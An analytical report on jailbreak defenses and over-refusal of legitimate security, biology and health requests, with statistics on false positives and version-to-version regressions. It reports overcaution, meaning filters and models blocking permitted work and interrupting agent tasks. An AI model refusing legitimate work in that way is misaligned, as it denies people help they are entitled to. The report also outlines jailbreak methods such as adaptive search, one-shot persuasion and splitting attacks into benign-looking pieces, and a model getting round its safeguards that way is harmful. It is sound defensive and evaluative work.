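One view is that patching can never end. Davies says his team has found more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he thinks labs are still far from stopping dedicated adversaries. Automation may make the attackers' work easier. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it describes as an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, an attacker may need only some computing time to break a defense that takes an expert seven hours.

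The opposing view is that safeguards don't have to be perfect to be useful. Most people who might misuse a model aren't experts, and many will give up if the known tricks fail. The rest have to spend more time, risk losing more accounts and leave more evidence. OpenAI's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and costly to find reflects this view.

Both views fit the evidence, because attacks can become harder without becoming impractical. Seven hours is much longer than 10 minutes, but still only one working day for an expert. How long the jailbreak lasts matters as much. If a lab takes a month to notice and block it, one day of work gives the attacker a month of access. If the lab blocks it within a day, the attacker has to keep finding new ones. Fast patches can therefore greatly increase the work needed to maintain access, even when each new jailbreak is no harder to find than the last,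 as long as the lab notices the jailbreaks.

Relying on patches is hardest to justify when one successful jailbreak could do catastrophic damage. A lab can then reduce the risk by limiting who gets the model or by delaying release until the safeguards are better. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

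The pause goes further than an ordinary patch because it keeps a new model from the public before anyone has reported a jailbreak in it. Anthropic still has to find and fix jailbreaks in the models that are already public, and it has to decide when its filters are good enough. Blocking a high share of known attacks would be a weak standard. A better one would be how long outside experts take to find a new universal jailbreak, and whether the lab would detect them before they finished.

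## What do the fixes cost legitimate users?

A lab can make its filters harder to get past by blocking more requests, but most of the extra requests it blocks will be harmless. This happens even with very accurate filters, because so few people ask for anything dangerous.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Suppose its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, though 0.05% is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest published classifier design would have refused.

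On these numbers, people send 1,000 harmful requests a day and the filter blocks 950 of them. It also blocks about 50,000 harmless requests, so the share of blocks that are correct is:

950 ÷ (950 + 50,000) ≈ 1.9%

Now suppose the lab patches the filter to stop a new jailbreak, and the patch raises the false positive rate to 0.5%.

| Per day | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 950 |
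| Harmless requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 500,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Even if the patch also raised the catch rate from 95% to 99%, it would stop only 40 more harmful requests a day while blocking 450,000 more harmless ones. If each mistaken block wasted a minute of someone's time, users would lose 7,500 more hours a day. That could be worthwhile if one of those 40 requests would have helped someone start an epidemic, but not if all 40 asked for exploit code that a free model would also write.

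A filter can be useful even when most of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Attackers usually send many requests, so a lab can look for accounts that keep triggering the filter.

The mistaken blocks also affect some users more than others. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are about security or biology, and all the mistaken blocks are among them. The filter then blocks 5% of those requests before the patch and 50% after it, while users asking about other topics see no change.

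Mistaken blocks are especially likely to interrupt long tasks. An AI agent might send 200 requests to finish one job. If each request has an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked by mistake, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the chance per request is 0.5%, it is about 63%.

### Who pays for the safety margin?

Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Its tests had shown that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching with the block let programmers and office workers use the new model sooner, but an older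 model answered most biology questions.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their own systems. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
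- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works. Blocks here are probably false positives.

Security workers do all of the last three kinds of work, so the safeguards block some of their requests deliberately and others by mistake. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related," including a request to read a blog post. Security veteran Matt Suiche found that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards, according to SC Media. Both were describing the launch version, before the June patch made false positives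 more common in coding and debugging.

Biologists had similar trouble. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite in the programming language Rust a widely used program for analyzing gene activity. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already moved several other programs to Rust, mostly with help from Opus models. Rust is designed to prevent common memory errors, and Anthropic's list of benign uses includes translating code into more secure languages. Because the program is for biology, it isn't clear which classifier flagged the request.

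The filters also affected ordinary health and science questions. The developer Salvatore Sanfilippo, quoted by Reece (2026), complained that they often blocked medical questions. The day after launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). By the time the article came out, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

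Few of these complaints include numbers. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* notes that Anthropic has an estimated 18 to 30 million users, so even 1% would be at least 180,000 people. It also describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where the only input was "hello!" This looks more like a fault than deliberate caution. Anthropic's launch figure, that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, was little comfort to the people affected, because a low average can still leave a few users almost completely without the model.

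OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can get in the way of harmless users and calls it a conservative starting point. The figure counts all potentially harmful activity, so it doesn't show how many more attacks the safeguards stopped. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example above, much of the increase could be legitimate work.

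Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Which defensive work do models refuse?

The best numbers on refusals of legitimate security work come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US college competition. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of these legitimate prompts, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals.

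| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without such words.

Models refused students more often when they said they were authorized or on the defending team, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% when they didn't. Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues reran the prompts without these statements, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is probably because attackers often claim to be security researchers, and models learn to treat the claim as a warning sign.

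These rates don't apply to current models, and they cover only refusals by the models themselves, without the newer filters. But defenders still have to ask about the techniques attackers use, so their legitimate requests can still be refused.

### How Anthropic loosened the filters

Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 7, 2026, about two months after launch. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, using comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier to match and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused.

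In its own testing across its products, Anthropic found that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version of the model, describes the same figure more narrowly, as the drop since launch in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description better fits the update's aim of helping people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology.

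If the launch filter blocked nearly all of these questions, an 85% drop would still leave about one in seven triggering a fallback. That figure also doesn't show whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says it still "generally" catches them, a much less precise claim than the 85% figure.

Researchers gained little from the update. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says this makes the model unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. The company argues that dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. For instance, scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic snake venom. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* adds that some users reported sessions stopping mid-task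 while Anthropic was adjusting the safeguards.

Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 than from the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic attributes this partly to a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier has become. Users still can't get Fable 5.1 itself to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

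This change also casts some doubt on the June patch, which blocked a technique used mostly to find vulnerabilities. Defenders temporarily lost help that Anthropic decided within months was safe to give everyone. The patch still had some purpose, since the exploit code in Amazon's report would remain off-limits even after the change.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Lowering a single classifier's threshold always risks blocking more harmless requests, but models can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they answer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They measured over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts a model refused, and harmful compliance as the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. The table shows results for five of the models on one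 set.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). If making a model safer always meant refusing more harmless requests, the correlation would be strongly negative. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, and Airavata did badly on both.

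This is good evidence that a lab can reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, but it doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared. Including poorly trained models such as Airavata can hide a trade-off among the better ones. Of the five models in the table, only Falcon complied with none of the harmful prompts, and it refused almost 12 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen. An earlier study of 32 models found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The audit compares different models, mostly small ones, so it can't show what happens when a lab patches one of them.

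Some of the over-refusal involved no dangerous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Better training could remove mistakes like these without giving attackers anything useful.

The OpenAI biology tests mentioned earlier come closer to a before-and-after comparison, though each model differs from the last in many ways. The tests measure the model's own answers, without the monitors around it. Recalculating the results as error rates makes the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol easier to see.

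| Type of request | Mistake | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Unnecessary refusal | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Dual use | Unsafe answer | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Severe risk | Unsafe answer | 4.2% | 5.7% |

Unnecessary refusals fell by 87%, while unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose by about a third. OpenAI calls the increase "a slight safety regression." Separate monitors also check these conversations, which makes the regression easier to accept, but they can block harmless requests too, so users may not get the full benefit of fewer refusals. Both measures improved over the longer period from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

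More refusals don't always make a model safer, either. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, grouped in sets of three. The prompts in each set described the same task but had different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

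The researchers scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the riskiest ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions but refused no more of the riskiest requests.

The scoring is flawed because even the riskiest prompts described legitimate research. One was a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward a treatment, but a model would lose points for helping. The low score for Opus 4.7 is still a warning, since users can lose help with harmless work without any gain in safety.

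### Which remedies help?

Fallback is the easiest remedy to offer because the user still gets an answer. It works well for everyday questions that an older model can handle. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, while Anthropic's products switch automatically. The company Origin argues that automatic switching can be worse than a refusal, because a refusal at least stops the work. A programmer may not want a different model to take over halfway through a complicated change, even with an on-screen notice.

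Anthropic's benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. When the safeguards intervened, an Opus model finished the task, which probably explains much of the gap. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for any task on which its safeguards intervened.

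Appeals are better suited to account bans than to single blocks. In the example at the start of this section, if 1% of people appealed their mistaken blocks, the lab would receive 500 appeals a day before the patch and 5,000 after it. Many of these appeals would need a reviewer who understands hacking or biology, and most people would have given up or found another tool before getting an answer.

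A lab can let users approve their own requests only when it doesn't suspect them of misuse. If OpenAI's monitors pause GPT-6 Astra because the model may be exceeding its authority, a person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue. In the API that other companies build on, the task stops. If a lab wrongly blocks a user it suspects of misuse, it can use the mistake as a training example, so an appeal may help later users even if it comes too late for the person who made it.

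Better classifiers help the most people without requiring anyone to prove who they are. The August biology update shows how much a lab can gain by describing harmless uses more carefully. But defenders and attackers sometimes send identical requests, so professionals need another way to show that their work is legitimate.

Under verified access, a lab checks a person or organization in advance and loosens the safeguards on their account. This avoids the problem that Campbell and colleagues found, because the lab relies on its own checks and not on a claim in the prompt that any attacker could copy. OpenAI has such programs for cybersecurity and biology, but still monitors their members and blocks the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers some Opus and Sonnet models with looser cyber safeguards, and the company plans to add Mythos models. Its Life Sciences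 Verification Program, developed with the US government, has enrolled its first participants.

The main weakness of these programs is that they exclude some legitimate users. Individuals can join OpenAI's cyber program by verifying their identity, but its biology program is only for organizations. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, though it was working with the government to expand access. Attackers also have reason to steal vetted accounts, so OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber program to use stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models. Opening the programs to more people would help more legitimate users, but labs would also have more accounts to check and protect.

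## Can an update weaken protections that worked before?

After an update, a model may answer a request that the previous version refused. Sometimes the lab intended this, as when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. In other cases, the update accidentally made an old jailbreak work again or made the model easier to jailbreak in general. A lab can patch a single jailbreak again, but a general weakness may need retraining.

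There is reasonable evidence that some new versions are easier to jailbreak than the ones they replaced, but little public evidence that patched jailbreaks have come back.

### Do fixed jailbreaks come back?

OpenAI ran robustness tests on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic tested Fable 5.1. Neither lab reported a patched jailbreak that began working again. OpenAI found no "material regressions" among the old jailbreaks it reran, but there may have been small ones, and it doesn't say how many jailbreaks it reran.

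The lack of published cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. To document a case, someone needs the original prompt, proof that it stopped working and a later test in which it worked again. Labs have all of these but little reason to publish them. Outside researchers often lack the prompt because bounty agreements keep it secret. One success after an update also proves little, because a model's answers can vary from one try to the next.

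*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports the closest public test, which tried the same attacks on two generations of models that accept both text and images. Twenty-six professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half were text only, and the other half made equivalent requests using images. The researchers sent every prompt to four models and later to their four successors. Raters who didn't know which model had produced each answer gave about 82,000 harm ratings, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

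| Developer | Older model | Attack success rate (with images / text only) | Newer model | Attack success rate (with images / text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 6.7% / 4.3% | GPT-5 | 27.4% / 26.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Under 3% / under 3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 19% / 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 72% / 63% | Pixtral Large | 50% / 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 36% / 32% | Qwen Omni | 35.4% / 33.5% |

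In both generations, raters found Claude's answers the least harmful and Pixtral's the most. But because the prompts were identical, at least 16% of them must have failed against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and worked against Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that attacks an older model resisted can work on its successor. It doesn't show that a fix stopped working, because these prompts weren't patched jailbreaks.

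The size of the change is uncertain. Ford and colleagues put the overall increase at 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, much less than their listed rates imply. They also describe a small fall for GPT on text-only prompts, but the listed rates show a large rise. The raters may also have introduced error, since 17 people scored the first generation and 12 scored the second. However, a stricter second group would have raised every model's rate, and Pixtral's rate fell.

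Refusals explain part of the pattern, because a refusal got the same score as a harmless answer, so a model could look safer just by refusing more. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, while Pixtral's refusals fell slightly and Qwen's rose. Claude refused most often in both generations.

### Is Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5?

The models in that study are now old, and each pair was a full generation apart. A more recent study, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), covers a smaller step, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Franco tested both models and the older Opus 4.8 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud and malware to child exploitation.

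An uncensored open-weight model attacked all three Claude models using two methods. In adaptive search, the attacker model drafts several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones based on the target's answers. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request only once, for example by appealing to authority.

An automatic scorer flagged answers that looked harmful, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful.

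| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Jailbreaks succeeded less than half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but they succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against either earlier model. The biggest change was in persuasion, which worked on 33 of the 7,826 requests against Fable 5 and 597 against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite worked almost as often as a full search.

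The increase varied by subject. On requests about crime and fraud, the success rate for persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. With both methods combined, 45.6% of attacks seeking help with psychological manipulation worked on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any subject in the study. The rate for cybersecurity requests stayed low, at 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1, and no attack asking for exploit development worked on either model.

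On child-safety requests, Fable 5.1's failure rate under adaptive search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, but its failure rate under persuasion rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. The combined rate barely changed, going from 5.15% to 5.02%.

### How much of the rise is real?

The judges are probably not the reason Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. It did worse no matter how many judges had to agree, and its rate was five times Fable 5's when all five had to agree. However, nobody has checked a large sample of the judges' decisions by hand.

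The newer attacker model is a bigger concern. Franco used it to test Fable 5.1 some months after testing the other two models, and it could have raised the success rate even if Fable had stayed the same. Franco argues that a better attacker would have helped about equally with both methods and wouldn't have made child-safety attacks less successful.

This argument is only partly convincing, because persuasion depends on a single draft, so a better writer may help more there than in a search that can discard bad drafts. The child-safety result is also hard to interpret because Franco also changed the scorer that selects answers for the judges during adaptive search. The judges confirmed 94% of the answers flagged by the new scorer on Fable 5.1, compared with 60% of those flagged on Fable 5. This suggests the new scorer was stricter, and it may have missed some harmful answers. Running the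 newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle much of this, but Franco hasn't done so and defends only the direction of the change, not its exact size.

Fable 5 also returned nothing on 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, the success rates for adaptive search are much closer, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's advantage against that method therefore came from not replying. The gap for persuasion remains, with a success rate almost 14 times as high for Fable 5.1.

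Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 is much worse at resisting persuasion when it engages. That may be right, but the two models didn't reply to all the same prompts. The published rates imply that Fable 5.1 replied to about 1,500 more persuasion prompts than Fable 5 and gave 564 more harmful answers. In principle, all 564 could have been answers to prompts that Fable 5 would have left unanswered. The distinction hardly matters to someone trying to misuse the model, since refusing to reply also prevents harmful answers.

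Anthropic's own tests also found a decline, without using Franco's attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports results on single harmful requests in seven languages:

| Setting | Harmless responses, Fable 5 | Harmless responses, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system message | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Claude.ai, with its system message | 99.54% | 99.53% |

Without a system message, the share of responses that failed the test rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5, mostly on questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many discouraged drug use. Franco saw the same pattern in a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1.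 About a fifth of the answers began with a refusal, a warning or an educational explanation, and most of those then gave the harmful content.

Anthropic's reviewers also found the new model "somewhat more susceptible" than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic exercise. Persuasion attacks exploit this kind of weakness, so the finding makes Franco's result more believable. Anthropic's results do not similarly support the child-safety improvement. In its tests of longer conversations on that subject, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time, compared with 88% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error.

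With Claude.ai's safety instructions in place, the two versions were practically equal on these requests, which shows that safeguards around a model can hide a difference between versions. A business that built on the API without adding its own instructions would have had the weaker protection. Franco also attacked the models through an API and didn't reproduce the system messages, output filters and monitoring around a finished product. The persuasion attacks might therefore work less often in Anthropic's app, but Anthropic's test doesn't show how much less, because it mostly measures responses to direct requests.

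The cyber safeguards seem to have held up in Fable 5.1. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 with an automated attacker that could contact the model up to 400 times per task and go back to an earlier point when a filter blocked it. The two models were about equally robust. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Franco's results don't cover Fable 5.2, so they can't show whether the weakness to persuasion remains.

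### When the lab means to allow more

Some apparent regressions are policy changes. For example, Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic makes this distinction because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

This change affects what counts as a jailbreak. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 files, each with a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to write a working exploit. Anthropic doesn't count these results as failures because its policy now permits both identifying flaws and demonstrating them. For the same reason, it wouldn't count it as a failure if the technique it blocked in June got Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in source code.

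Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible jailbreaks, and Anthropic rejected one because the model had only found and patched a vulnerability. In the other 10, testers split an attack into pieces that each looked like defensive or educational work, which the policy also allows. Four of those attacks led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

A lab that writes the policy and grades the tests could turn a failure into a pass by declaring the behavior acceptable. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, since its policy for Opus 5 already allowed searches of source code. But anyone comparing two versions should grade both against the same policy, then check separately whether the policy has changed.

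Deliberate loosening doesn't explain much of Franco's result, because the changes Anthropic describes concern cybersecurity and biology, while persuasion's effectiveness increased most on subjects such as fraud and abusive speech.

### What could cause a regression?

No public experiment shows that a particular patch weakened another protection. A lab could test for this by training two copies of a model, one with the patch and one without, and running the same attacks on both. Outside researchers can't do this with a closed model. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the changes they found to any part of a model's training or filters, and Franco's comparison has the same limitation. Several explanations for the changes are plausible, but some have more evidence than others.

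Pressure to reduce over-refusal is the explanation for weakened protections with the most evidence, though all of it is circumstantial. Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests may also make it refuse fewer harmful ones. The newer GPT and Claude models in Ford's study refused less and gave more harmful answers, and Fable 5.1 replied to more of Franco's prompts than Fable 5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar tradeoff on biology questions.

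Anthropic's over-refusal tests don't fit this explanation well. Without a system message, Fable 5 already refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts, and Fable 5.1 refused none. That left almost no room for improvement on the test, so trying to reduce such refusals would be an unlikely reason for a much larger rise in harmful answers. Anthropic may have been trying to reduce other kinds of refusal that the test doesn't measure.

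**Interference between training goals** may also weaken protections, because a model uses the same weights for many tasks and training that improves one behavior can change another. Fable 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but Anthropic found that it cooperates with misuse and accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model that follows users more closely might be easier to persuade, though Anthropic doesn't draw this connection and nobody has tested it.

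Interference can also make a model refuse too much. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These figures cover the model and its filters together, so they don't show whether training or filtering caused the additional refusals of harmless requests.

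**A new base model** could cause a regression because refusal training has to teach it which requests to refuse from a different starting point. Training examples that closed the gaps in one model's refusals may leave gaps in another's. This could explain some of the changes between generations in Ford's study, but nobody has separated the effect of a new base model from that of the other changes in those models. It could also matter for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as a new model despite the small change in its version number.

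**Classifiers tuned to an older model** could miss attacks after an update, because some of them use the model's internal activity, which differs from model to model. The mechanism is well understood, but there is no documented case of a jailbreak returning because of it. It also can't explain the decline in Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests, because Anthropic ran those tests without its production classifiers.

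### What regression tests miss

To run a regression test, a lab needs a library of old jailbreaks and a record of what each one produced. It reruns the jailbreaks on the new version with all the safeguards on, repeating each one several times because answers vary. Before releasing the model, it compares the results with the old ones and patches any jailbreak that works again.

These tests can't find an attack that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's regression tests on GPT-6 Astra found no failures, for example, but OpenAI still found working jailbreaks when it searched for new techniques.

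A library of past jailbreaks contains only attacks that once worked. Persuasion worked on just 33 of Franco's requests against Fable 5, so a library built from those successes would have left out the thousands of persuasion prompts that failed. Rerunning only those successes on Fable 5.1 could easily have missed most of the new weakness. Labs should therefore also rerun a sample of attacks that the old version resisted.

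Old, well-known tricks belong in that sample too. Franco tried fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they worked in less than 0.2% of attempts. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1, though they would have made a cleaner comparison between versions because they follow fixed rules and don't need an attacker model.

OpenAI tests every model on the same fixed set of jailbreak prompts, so the results can be compared. On the cyber prompts, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval 54% to 64%) to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra (88% to 94%), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

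The same set also contains a possible regression. GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, with confidence intervals that narrowly miss overlapping. The prompts' bias against earlier models could account for the whole difference if more prompts targeted GPT-5.6 than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't give the proportions. A lab can avoid this bias by choosing its test prompts before it trains the new version.

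A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful as a lab trains its models on similar ones. OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over several messages reduces this problem because OpenAI hadn't used those attackers in training. If an attacker gets 10 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also improved on this test.

Searching for new attacks takes a lot of computing. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming for Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time, not counting what the attackers needed. Few labs could do that for every new snapshot or retrained classifier, but rerunning a fixed library takes far less computing. A lab could also add one-shot persuasion to its routine tests, since it takes only one rewrite per request and showed the largest change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

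## What do labs disclose when safety behavior changes?

Labs usually announce a new model version, but they may not mention how its safety behavior has changed. They announce changes to classifiers less often. A user whose request worked last week and fails today may therefore be unable to tell whether the lab changed something.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for May 28, 2026, describes changes to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model in ChatGPT, including its readability, tone and answer length, and the loss of an editing feature. OpenAI published safety scores for the same update ten weeks later, in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026). The scores show the share of responses that broke no OpenAI policy when OpenAI tested the models on deliberately difficult prompts, without the filters around them.

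| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

By these scores, the May update made the model much safer on sexual content and gore, but OpenAI did not mention this in its note to users. The release notes have no entry for the June update, which brought the largest gain on self-harm, or for the August update, which reversed part of that gain. OpenAI recorded both updates elsewhere, including in its developer changelog.

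OpenAI disclosed the August losses in the system card, reporting statistically significant declines on gore, sexual content and self-harm. It added that live tests had shown no rise in bad responses about self-harm. It also said that the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" now covered two versions, a new one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the July one in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

When a lab leaves an improvement on self-harm out of its release notes, the likelier reason is that labs find such changes hard to describe, since security can't explain the omission. In an August 2024 entry, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how a model's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating this was "an ongoing area of research in itself."

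### Where outsiders can look

The four companies publish different things, and none of these channels gives a full history of a model's safeguards.

| Company | What outsiders can see | Do classifier and threshold changes appear? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model release notes, developer changelog, system card change logs, retirement dates, an error code for cyber blocks | Not in the model release notes or GPT-6 Astra's change log |
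| Anthropic | System card change logs, help pages, instructions for its apps, refusal categories | Some dated classifier changes, but no threshold values |
| Google | Release notes, retirement dates, block reasons, filter settings that developers can adjust | Google has announced a change to the default filter settings |
| SpaceXAI | Grok's instructions, in a public repository | The instructions can't show them |

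The change log in GPT-6 Astra's system card is typical of what such logs cover. In September 2026, OpenAI used it to clarify its alignment tests, correct some health scores and add appendices on new products. The log includes OpenAI's disclosure that it had misconfigured a health test, but readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI has adjusted a filter since launch.

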